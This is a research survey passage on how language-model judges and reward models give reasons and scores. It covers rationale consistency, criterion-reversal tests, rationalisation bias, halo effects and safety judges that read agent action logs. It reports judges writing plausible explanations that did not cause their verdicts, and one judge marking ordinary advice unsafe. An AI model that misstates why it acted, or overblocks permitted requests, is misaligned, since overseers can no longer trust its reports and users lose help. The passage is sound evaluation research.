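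### Do judges give the reasons people give?

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's reasons with a person's. The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped the vague ones, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. The judge being tested lists its five main reasons and then picks the better answer. In a set-up called MetaJudge, another language model matches the two lists, pairing each of the judge's reasons with at most one of the person's. The judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the person's reasons that the judge recovers.

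In one case, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a message about playing your game in advance to relieve stress. The user sets a limit of 100, which the annotator read as characters. The annotator preferred answer B and made four points: A never names the product, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 gave three of the four points, but o3-mini gave none. It praised B's emojis and clear labels, and gave B credit for a heading about staying under 100 characters rather than checking the length.

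Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", an unfortunate term because in AI safety it usually describes a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Here it means only that a model reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and there is no evidence in the experiment that o3-mini was hiding anything.

Across the whole test, o3-mini chose the better answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of people's reasons. Part of this shortfall comes from the measure itself, because a list of five reasons can't match all of a list of seven, and a second annotator would probably not give all the same reasons either. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is therefore more informative than how far the models fall short of 100%.

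Reasoning reward models such as RM-R1 learn from a reward that depends only on the verdict. To see how this affects the reasons a model gives, the researchers trained one model this way and another on the product of two rewards, one for the verdict and one for giving reasons that match people's. The second reward is larger when the matching reasons come early in the list.

| Training | Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | Human reasons recovered, creative writing |
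|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding the second reward nearly eliminated such reasons. It also made the model's reasons match people's more closely, but mostly on the kind of data used in training. On creative writing, with different annotators, the match improved by only 1.4 points over the untrained model.

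Verdicts improved along with the reasons. For the larger of two models, average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench (a test with objectively correct answers) rose from 80.3% to 84.6%. A policy trained with the improved reward model scored 69.1 on creative-writing prompts, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only version. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't fit a reference explanation. They similarly find that the fit between verdicts and reference reasons helps predict how well a trained policy performs, beyond what accuracy predicts.

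Rationale consistency is therefore useful, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. A judge can learn which reasons people tend to give and list them beside a verdict it reached in some other way. A faithful judge can also score zero, for example if it chose an answer for its length and gives that as its reason. The best evidence that a judge can have one property without the other comes from a variant that Wang, Liu and colleagues abandoned. When they rewarded the model only for matching people's reasons, its verdicts began to contradict its reasoning. Multiplying that reward by the reward for a correct verdict deals with the contradiction, because good reasons usually support the correct verdict, but it doesn't require the reasons to have caused the verdict.

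Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, make the related criticism that matching a reference explanation does not necessarily show that the reasons support the verdict. Their method assesses the justification itself and, when several sampled judgments reach the same correct verdict, trains the judge to prefer the better-justified ones. This is closer to what a reader of the reasons wants, though an argument can support a verdict without being what led the judge to it.

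Mismatched reasons matter most when someone acts on them. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a medical answer about pregnancy that a language-model judge and a clinician both marked as incomplete, with scores of 60% and 50%. The clinician was concerned that the answer didn't warn about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge identified other omissions. Revising the answer to fix those omissions would add material the clinician considered unnecessary and still leave out the warning.

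### Reversing the criterion

A more direct test is to change a supposed cause and see whether the verdict changes too. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with HealthBench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, after finding that they could often predict a judge's verdicts from the criteria alone. They had trained a small text classifier to predict whether the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, would mark a criterion as satisfied, without showing the classifier the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5.

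The result shows that the verdicts are predictable, but not that the judge ignores the answers. If most answers fail the same criteria, a classifier can predict many verdicts even when the judge reads every answer. The classifier associated words such as "not" and "fail" with unsatisfied criteria, but HealthBench includes faults among its criteria, and an answer that avoids a fault correctly leaves that criterion unsatisfied.

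The reversal tests checked whether the judge's verdicts followed the criteria. In one, another 7-billion-parameter model rewrote 1,000 criteria to mean the opposite, while the conversations and answers stayed the same. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. In the other test, the criterion stayed the same and the model wrote one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. It got both wrong in 17.8% and gave the two answers the same verdict in the rest.

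The first test has a weakness that its headline figures don't show. In 82% of the Gemma cases and 65% of the Llama cases, the judge marked both the original criterion and its reversal as unsatisfied. Both verdicts can be correct. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reversed version requires it to advise against seeing one. An answer that never mentions doctors satisfies neither. The verdict has to change only when the reversed version is a true complement, such as "does not recommend seeing a doctor". The researchers inspected the rewritten criteria by hand, but so many double failures suggest that a good number were opposites rather than complements.

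The second test avoids this problem, although a small model may sometimes have failed to write an answer that violated the criterion. The test's result is poor enough to show that Qwen2.5-7B is not a reliable judge of these criteria, but Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and the finding may not apply to stronger models.

### Do stronger judges follow the criteria?

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a similar test on five newer judges, from GPT-5.4-mini to the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol. Each judge read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether they were safe under a written set of rules. Replacing strict rules with lenient ones covering the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe. These judges clearly use the rules, and their verdicts changed in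 the right direction, but the test doesn't establish how many should have changed.

The researchers also reworded the rules, and three annotators confirmed that every version kept the original meaning. To allow for randomness, the researchers subtracted the rate at which each judge changed its verdict when given the same prompt again. Moving the exceptions to the front of the rules changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and restructuring sentences changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.6-sol showed no extra changes.

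Real changes had several times the effect of cosmetic ones in Weng and colleagues' figures, which don't support their conclusion that judges respond to both with comparable strength. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict no more often after an equivalent rewording than on a plain rerun, so those changes look like ordinary noise. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of the verdicts it changed after rewording were on clear-cut cases.

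A score can also go wrong after the judge has understood the criterion. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept every criterion the same and reversed only the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. The scores should be the same once converted back to the usual scale. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the original task, but 80.8% after the reversal. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 86.2% to 81.9%.

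Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale reduced agreement more than repeating the scoring did in 34 of 35 combinations, and by over two percentage points more in 30. Most judges were steadiest on whether a summary was consistent with its source, which they could check against the text, and less steady on coherence or relevance. The obvious explanation is that judges tend to give high numbers to good work even when the scale is reversed. A judge may correctly decide that a summary is excellent but write the wrong number, so that the score doesn't follow from its correct explanation. Scoring in both directions and averaging the results brought the scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but required scoring each item twice.

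*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined how judges checked customer-support conversations against rules in Korean and English. One judge correctly identified the relevant behaviour but applied a Korean rule containing a negation the wrong way round. The error was not visible in the judge's explanation alone.

Judges also make the opposite error, giving a reason that may well explain the verdict but isn't in the rubric. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for copied public code, because the answer hadn't explicitly called them a necessary safeguard. Another judge disregarded an explicit criterion and rewarded an answer for being in English, the language of the prompt. If the stated reasons are faithful, readers can use them to find such mistakes.

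### Labels that should not matter

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, study what they call rationalisation bias, where a judge writes a persuasive explanation that cites features of the text that didn't cause its verdict. They gave pairs of summaries to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments, the same language model had written the two summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. They then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older, simpler program. In other runs, they swapped the labels or used a credible-looking badge that carried no information.

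With a plain prompt, the original labels shifted verdicts only in the direction the labels favoured. But this measure is a share of the total shift, so it doesn't show how large the shift was. Swapping the labels produced almost no shift towards the other summary, which is odd if the judges were responding to the labels' content. The effect was clearer when judges gave a verdict under swapped labels and then learned the correct ones. They changed the verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Some of these changes may come from a general tendency to revise after any correction.

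The explanations changed too, even where the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report average differences of about 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximally different). These figures look too high, because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on the scale as they define it. Their numbers from another experiment are more plausible. When they padded one summary with repetitive text that added no content, the explanations for unchanged verdicts differed by 0.14 to 0.18.

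Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge commit to its evidence first. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each one, and may not yet say which summary is better. The notes are then locked. Using only these notes, the judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the scores are added up, normally with equal weights, to decide the verdict. The researchers compared this with a plain prompt and with a prompt that only told the judge to consider the four criteria:

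| | Plain prompt | Criteria in the prompt | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed verdict after learning the correct labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift in verdicts towards the padded summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echo the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Ties when there were no labels | almost none | 71–84% | 82–94% |

Listing criteria in the prompt made the judges more vulnerable to padding. This may be because a judge can use a heading such as "completeness" to justify a preference for length. Fixing the evidence first worked much better.

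The last row complicates the comparison because a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few verdicts left to shift, even though a tie is the right verdict on two equivalent summaries. As a training reward, ties would give the policy nothing to learn from. The experiments cover only summaries and small judges, and the results have no confidence intervals.

Proof-Before-Preference removes one route to unfaithful reasons, because a verdict can't influence notes that the judge wrote before it. The final sum is also faithful by construction, as in ReVeR. But the judge may already lean towards one summary while choosing what to quote, and the experiments don't test whether each score follows from its notes.

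### Judges can agree without being faithful

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, reports results that seem much more reassuring. Lin used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, as six judges to grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. More expensive models gave nearly the same scores. The judges gave every blank answer sheet zero and the official answers an average of 99% of full marks.

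This doesn't conflict with the regression results of Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Lin measures whether different judges give the same answer the same score, while the regression tests whether one judge's overall verdict follows from its own criterion scores. Suppose three judges all give 8 to long answers and 5 to short ones, and all write that accuracy decided it. They agree perfectly, but none of them is faithful. Two judges that faithfully report and apply their weights can still prefer different answers about the blocked drain, because they weight helpfulness and safety differently.

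Lin notes that judges can agree and all be wrong. The data rule out one shared bias, a preference for longer answers, because Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but earned almost the same average score. Without human graders, though, the study can't rule out other biases the judges share.

Lin uses "rubric" to mean the official answer as well as the written criteria. A further experiment on 12 of the questions removed first the criteria and then the official answer. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Removing the official answer as well reduced reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. On essay questions, the judges barely distinguished between the six writers, with or without a rubric. Many tasks that call for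 a reward model are more like these essays than like questions with an official answer.

The level that a judge with the full rubric reports for each criterion may not explain the total score, because the judges reached much the same totals without any criteria. When they had no rubric, they may have worked out equivalent criteria from the official answer. Alternatively, even with the rubric, they may have compared the answer directly with the official one and filled in the levels to fit. Either process would produce the same scores and the same agreement between judges.

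## Does each score measure only the quality it names?

If a judge fills in its criterion scores to fit an overall impression, every score measures that impression as well as the quality in its label. This is a form of inter-dimension dependence, in which other qualities influence a score meant to measure only one. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 70B scored a news summary about a football coach for relevance, or how well it selects the important content. The judge criticized the summary for several omissions that do bear on relevance, such as the reason for the coach's second firing, but also for being "somewhat disjointed", which concerns coherence.

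A developer who sees the low relevance score may try to add content to the summaries, when part of the problem was how the sentences fit together. The weights also lose their stated meaning, as they do when a helpfulness score rises with length. If a fifth of the relevance score reflects coherence, equal weights on the two scores give coherence 60% of the total.

### Why correlated scores are not proof

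Scores on different qualities often rise and fall together. In the regression study by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. But someone who writes relevant summaries probably writes coherent ones too, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate. ArmoRM's verbosity correction has the same problem, because it also removes any correlation between scores and length that arises when better answers need more words.

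Raw correlations between essay scores are weak evidence about whether each score measures only the quality it names. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.64 between human scores for five writing competencies, and averages from 0.48 to 0.79 for twelve language-model judges. Sunkavalli attributes most of the correlation to real differences between writers and doesn't treat it as evidence of a fault in the judges.

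A more direct test is to alter one quality and see which scores change, as Fein and colleagues did with length. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of edit to do this and found that language models did confuse criteria. The edits are difficult to design. Adding grammatical errors to a summary is easy, but making it less relevant without changing anything else is much harder.

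### CorrGap: looking where qualities come apart

Li and Chaturvedi avoid editing by using texts that people have already scored on several dimensions. Their measure, CorrGap, compares a judge's accuracy on texts of even quality with its accuracy on texts that are good in some ways and bad in others. For a target dimension such as relevance, it works as follows:

1. Convert the human scores on each dimension to percentiles, since people may use the scale differently for different dimensions.
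2. For each text, calculate how far its percentile on the target dimension, $p_i$, lies from the average of its percentiles on the others: $\Delta = |\,p_i - \operatorname{mean}_{k \neq i}(p_k)\,|$.
3. Take all the texts with the same human score on the target dimension. Put the half with the larger $\Delta$ in the "mixed" group and the rest in the "even" group. Repeat for every possible score.
4. In each group, compute the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores on the target dimension. CorrGap is the difference:

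$$\text{CorrGap}_i = \big|\operatorname{corr}_{\text{even}}(s_i, \hat{s}_i) - \operatorname{corr}_{\text{mixed}}(s_i, \hat{s}_i)\big|$$

Here $s_i$ is the human score and $\hat{s}_i$ the judge's. Suppose a summary is at the 80th percentile for relevance and at the 20th, 30th and 40th for the other three dimensions. Its $\Delta$ is 50, so it probably belongs to the mixed group. A judge whose relevance scores depend partly on coherence will score this summary's relevance too low. The same judge's error will be small for a summary at the 80th percentile for relevance and the 70th, 75th and 80th for the rest, because its other qualities are rated about as highly. A judge that scores each dimension independently should be about equally accurate in both groups, so its CorrGap should be near zero.

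Li and Chaturvedi checked the measure on FactScore, a scorer that should rarely mix up dimensions. FactScore splits a summary into single facts and calculates the share that the source supports, so awkward phrasing should barely affect the score. They compared FactScore with a general judge that writes an analysis and then a score, using SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. With correlations multiplied by 100, FactScore's CorrGap on consistency was 5.0 to 5.9 across three underlying models, which is within the range expected by chance. The general judge's was 12.0 to 22.4, well outside that range. Without the matching in step 3, two of the three FactScore results became significant, so the matching is necessary.

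They then tested ten models on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews, with up to three ways of prompting each model. Every combination of model and prompting method showed significant dependence on some dimensions, and usually on all four for news summaries. Average CorrGap ranged from 11.9 to 21.7. People agreed with each other about equally well on mixed and even texts, so the gap probably isn't just due to mixed texts being harder to score.

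Larger models were generally more accurate but not reliably more independent. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote an analysis before scoring, its correlation with human scores was 41.5, compared with 27.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but its CorrGap was slightly worse, at 18.3 against 16.6. This may be partly arithmetic, because a judge that is inaccurate on even texts has little accuracy to lose on mixed ones. The lowest average CorrGap came from the smaller Llama in a set-up where its correlation with human scores was only 21.4. A low CorrGap is therefore a good sign only if the judge is also accurate.

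### Deleting the irrelevant evidence

Telling the judge that other qualities must not influence the score made almost no difference. Li and Chaturvedi propose DimCheck, which edits the judge's written analysis instead. For each of the other dimensions in turn, a language model deletes any evidence that concerns that dimension but not the one being scored. The judge then reads the edited analysis and gives a new score. In one relevance assessment, DimCheck deleted a complaint that the summary got a football club's partner wrong, which is a matter of consistency.

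| Average CorrGap over four tasks | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, then score | 18.3 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| With an instruction to ignore other dimensions | 18.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| With all dimensions scored together | 18.9 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| With DimCheck | 16.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

DimCheck reduced CorrGap by 10% to 15% and left accuracy about the same, but most of the dependence remained. Poor editing is unlikely to be the main reason, because human annotators agreed with DimCheck in 85% to 95% of cases about which of two analyses contained irrelevant evidence. A more likely reason is that the judge still has the original text when it gives the new score, so a disjointed summary can get a lower relevance score even if the analysis no longer mentions that it is disjointed.

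### The halo effect in essay marking

Researchers in education have long studied the same problem in human markers, which they call the halo effect. Sunkavalli's audit applies their methods to language models. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on five competencies, and repeated the scoring three times.

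A statistical model first predicts every score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. What remains is the residual $e$, the amount by which a judge scored an essay higher or lower than predicted. Residual halo is the average correlation between the residuals for different competencies:

$$H = \operatorname{mean}_{i<j}\ \operatorname{Corr}(e_i, e_j)$$

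$H$ measures whether a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted for argument. High overall quality doesn't raise $H$ by itself, because the prediction already accounts for it. The mean $H$ across the judges was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

Whether this is worse than human marking depends on how one does the sums. For the planned comparison, Sunkavalli used two sets of English essays that trained people had scored on several traits. Their residual halo was 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the judges looked somewhat worse. But the two groups had marked different essays, in different languages, against different rubrics. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays and fitted one statistical model to the people and the judges together:

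| Residual halo, same essays and same model | Two human raters | Judges (median) |
|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Second essay set | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 |

The human raters now looked worse, although their ratings had not changed. This is probably because the model estimates the score an essay deserves from the scores it receives. When it has only human ratings, it treats any impression the two raters share as part of the essay's quality. Once the judges' scores are added, it treats the same impression as a deviation from the predicted score. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that the second comparison came only after the result of the first was known. I would put little weight on comparisons of halo figures between studies.

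### Judges that separate criteria, but not as experts do

Other evidence suggests that judges do keep criteria apart. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, score the SummEval summaries. They then measured how closely each judge's scores on one criterion matched its scores on another, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical scores and about 0 for chance agreement. The average over all pairs of criteria was 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen, close to the 0.05 for expert raters and far below the 0.45 for crowd workers.

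However, the experts and Gemma differed in which qualities they scored alike. Experts' scores for consistency and fluency were positively correlated (0.43), while Gemma's were negatively correlated (−0.42). Gemma's highest correlation was between coherence and fluency (0.53), which had a weak negative correlation in the experts' scores (−0.17).

Low alpha is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because alpha falls when one set of scores is higher on average than the other, even if the two rise and fall together. Gemma usually scored fluency lower than the experts did, so its scores had an alpha of −0.38 with theirs despite a rank correlation of 0.25. This may explain why Li and Chaturvedi found significant dependence on all four dimensions with the same Gemma model and summaries.

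Haldar and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to split the judges' hidden state just before the score into features. For each criterion, they kept the few dozen features that were active more often on summaries experts had rated well than on those rated badly, or the reverse. For Gemma, features chosen for the same criterion from two halves of the data overlapped by 86%, and features chosen for different criteria by 62%. Qwen's figures were 83% and 40%. This fits the idea that the judges represent the criteria separately, but the expert ratings used to choose the features also differ between criteria, which could account for some of the gap.

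Next, they trained probes, simple models that predict the expert rating from those features. On 320 new summaries, the probes agreed with experts more closely than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases, but the two gains on relevance were within the margin of error. On fluency, alpha rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen.

Some of that gain comes from learning how generous the experts were. They gave 86% of the summaries full marks for fluency, and the probes learned from 1,280 expert ratings, while the judges had none. Fitting the judges' output to expert ratings in a similar way narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so the hidden state does seem to hold information about quality that is missing from the score. The evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the judges use this information when scoring. The judges' low fluency scores may also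 have followed the rubric, which penalises capitalisation errors. The summaries are entirely in lower case, and the experts evidently didn't mark them down for it.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once?

A judge can check each criterion in a separate request or return all the verdicts together. Separate requests prevent one verdict from influencing the next. In Sunkavalli's audit, they lowered the median residual halo across six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. They don't remove the problem, because the judge still reads the whole text each time. Li and Chaturvedi's main results all come from judges that scored one dimension at a time, and scoring the dimensions together made dependence clearly worse for only one of three models.

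The effect on accuracy is less clear. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found that judges were more accurate on instruction-following criteria when they checked them one at a time. But the benchmark's design favours that result. They had four models judge whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which the four did not all agree, so the test concentrates on criteria that caused trouble for whole-checklist judging. They then took most of the correct labels from cases where the same models agreed when judging those criteria individually.

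Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used human labels from seven existing benchmarks instead. They ran three inexpensive judges both ways on about 5,000 verdicts, which gave 27 comparisons. Accuracy was similar in 16 comparisons and clearly different in four, and the other seven were inconclusive. Only two differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both were on essays by learners of English, where seeing the whole rubric raised accuracy by 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both judges had marked these essays too harshly without the whole rubric and were less harsh with it. The effect still varied by criterion. Luna's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

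Whole-rubric and separate requests were similarly accurate, but switching between them changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts. Even repeating an identical whole-rubric request changed 13.8% of verdicts on a sample. Using separate requests meant sending five times as many, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much because a judge has to write reasoning for every criterion either way.

Text length may matter more than either study could show, since both used fairly short texts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested judges on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents averaging 49,400, and found that batching criteria saved effort but reduced accuracy. The wording of the criteria matters too. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), short keyword descriptions generally worked better than long guidelines for scoring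 separate traits, while longer descriptions often helped with a single overall score. The suggested explanation is that long trait descriptions interfere with one another.

Requesting each verdict separately, rather than all at once, may make little difference to training. *MatrixReward* (2026) reports an average of 63.02 over four benchmarks with separate verdicts and 62.23 with all verdicts in one request, which used 74% fewer judge tokens. Batching is reasonable if only the total score matters. A developer who intends to read or reweight the individual scores has more reason to use separate requests.

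### When judges disagree about what "safety" means

A score can also fail to measure what it names because the name is vague. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges six yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether it was safe and whether it gave enough warnings. One group of 300 prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. Another 56 concerned violence, crime and other overt harms. This table gives the agreement between judges in English, again as Krippendorff's alpha:

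| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Judges agreed most about refusals of overtly harmful requests, which are easy to recognise. They agreed least about the cultural sensitivity of responses to those requests and about the safety of advice. The pattern was similar in the five other languages tested, where agreement on safety stayed near zero for advice and ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 for overt harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while most of the other judges usually marked it safe. No human labels settled which reading was right, but a policy trained on Haiku's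 safety score would learn quite different behaviour from one trained on another judge's.

Raw agreement hides this problem. The judges gave matching safety verdicts on 74% of the English advice, but judges that nearly always answer "safe" will often match by chance. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the answers, gave the same safety verdict to all the advice in all six languages, so its verdicts couldn't distinguish one answer from another.

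Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations in English and Hindi. The model marked one answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation. The reason it gave was a lack of warnings, but the English version lacked them too. In several other cases, the model described a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the answer safe. A developer who looked only at the safety verdicts would have missed the problem.

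## Does changing the criteria or weights change a trained model as intended?

A developer who finds that a judge misses dangerous advice when it scores safety will probably reword the safety criterion or give it more weight. For this to work, the reward model's scores must change accordingly, and a policy trained on the new scores must behave as the developer intended. Checking the scores takes much less compute because it needs no training run, but the policy's behavior is usually what the developer wants to change.

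### Giving a reward model a new principle

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to judge answers by a written principle, such as favouring clear, concise language without jargon. The model reads the principle, the prompt and a list of answers, reasons in writing, then scores and ranks the answers. The researchers wrote 200 principles on content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained the model on 150 and kept the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench.

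RABench contains 1,002 rankings of answers, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of answers. Ten language models wrote the answers after being told to follow one of the 50 principles. Four stronger models ranked the answers by how well they followed the principle, and an algorithm kept the longest ordering that most of the four supported. Two people then checked each ranking, and only those that both accepted stayed in.

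| Model | Accuracy on RABench pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Best single-score reward model tested | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardAnything's starting model | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything without principles, in training or in use | 67.4% |

The model in the last row never saw a principle but still ordered two-thirds of the pairs correctly, presumably because some answers were better by almost any standard. Principles therefore account for about 14 points of RewardAnything's accuracy, not for everything above the 50% expected from guessing. The top two models also have an advantage, because GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that ranked the answers and RewardAnything learned from rankings by the same four.

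On RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues gave the model a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length. The model's accuracy depended on how they worded the principle, and explicit priorities and structured rules worked best. They reported a record average of 86.4%, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that this figure uses the wrong formula. Counting the benchmark's four domains equally gives 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% of an RM-R1 model four times as large.

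*RLBFF* also introduces PrincipleBench, a set of 487 answer pairs. For each pair, all three human annotators agreed that one answer satisfies a given principle and the other doesn't. These labels are more trustworthy than a consensus of language models. However, the principles all concern faults that most readers would dislike, such as incorrect information, repetition or missing requirements, so a reward model that ignored the principle and picked the better answer overall would often be right. A stricter test would use pairs in which the better answer depends on the principle.

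### When a new definition contradicts training

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested what judges do when the written standard conflicts with what they learned in training. The study gave 13 judges, including three built specifically for safety, altered definitions of "unsafe". One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for support resources. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed 5% on average.

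The judges were about as accurate with the standard definition as with no definition, so high accuracy on an ordinary safety benchmark is no evidence that a judge follows the policy in its prompt.

Most of the judges could apply an unusual rule. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, they classified every example correctly, although the Claude models and a few others still marked some harmful prompts as unsafe. In another version, Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", and removed any mention of safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have. The word "safety" apparently leads judges to apply a standard they have already learned, so a developer with an unusual policy may do better to describe the behaviour without using the word.

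These results look worse than those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges often changed their verdicts when strict rules became lenient, though the prompts, judges and definitions all differed. Both are more encouraging than the reversal tests on an older, smaller judge, but neither supports the assumption that a judge will apply whatever standard a developer writes.

### Earlier ways to steer a policy

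Researchers steered policies by named qualities well before rubrics became common. SteerLM, a 2023 method, does this without reinforcement learning. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the method, one model predicts attribute values, such as helpfulness and verbosity, for a large set of existing answers. Developers then fine-tune the policy to write each answer given the prompt and those values. Afterwards, a user can request high helpfulness and low verbosity in the prompt.

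SteerLM relies on the policy having learned what the values mean. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method didn't enforce a match between the requested values and the answer, and adds a training stage that does. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the text low probability. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses SteerLM-style attribute lists as a baseline for its own method.

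Directional Preference Alignment, from *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024), lets the user specify a trade-off as a direction. With helpfulness and verbosity as the two dimensions, the direction (0.8, −0.6) corresponds to the reward

$$r = 0.8\, r_{\text{helpfulness}} - 0.6\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

and leads to shorter answers. The squares of the two numbers add up to 1, so the user chooses how the qualities trade off but not how large the reward is overall.

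OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) came closer to a modern rubric. A judge checks simple propositions about an answer, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology or judgemental language. Developers write down how answers with different combinations should rank, fit weights $w_i$ to those rankings, and add the result to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

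$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the judge's result on proposition $i$. *QA-LIGN* (2025) also uses written criteria to shape a policy during training, with weights that its designers chose by hand.

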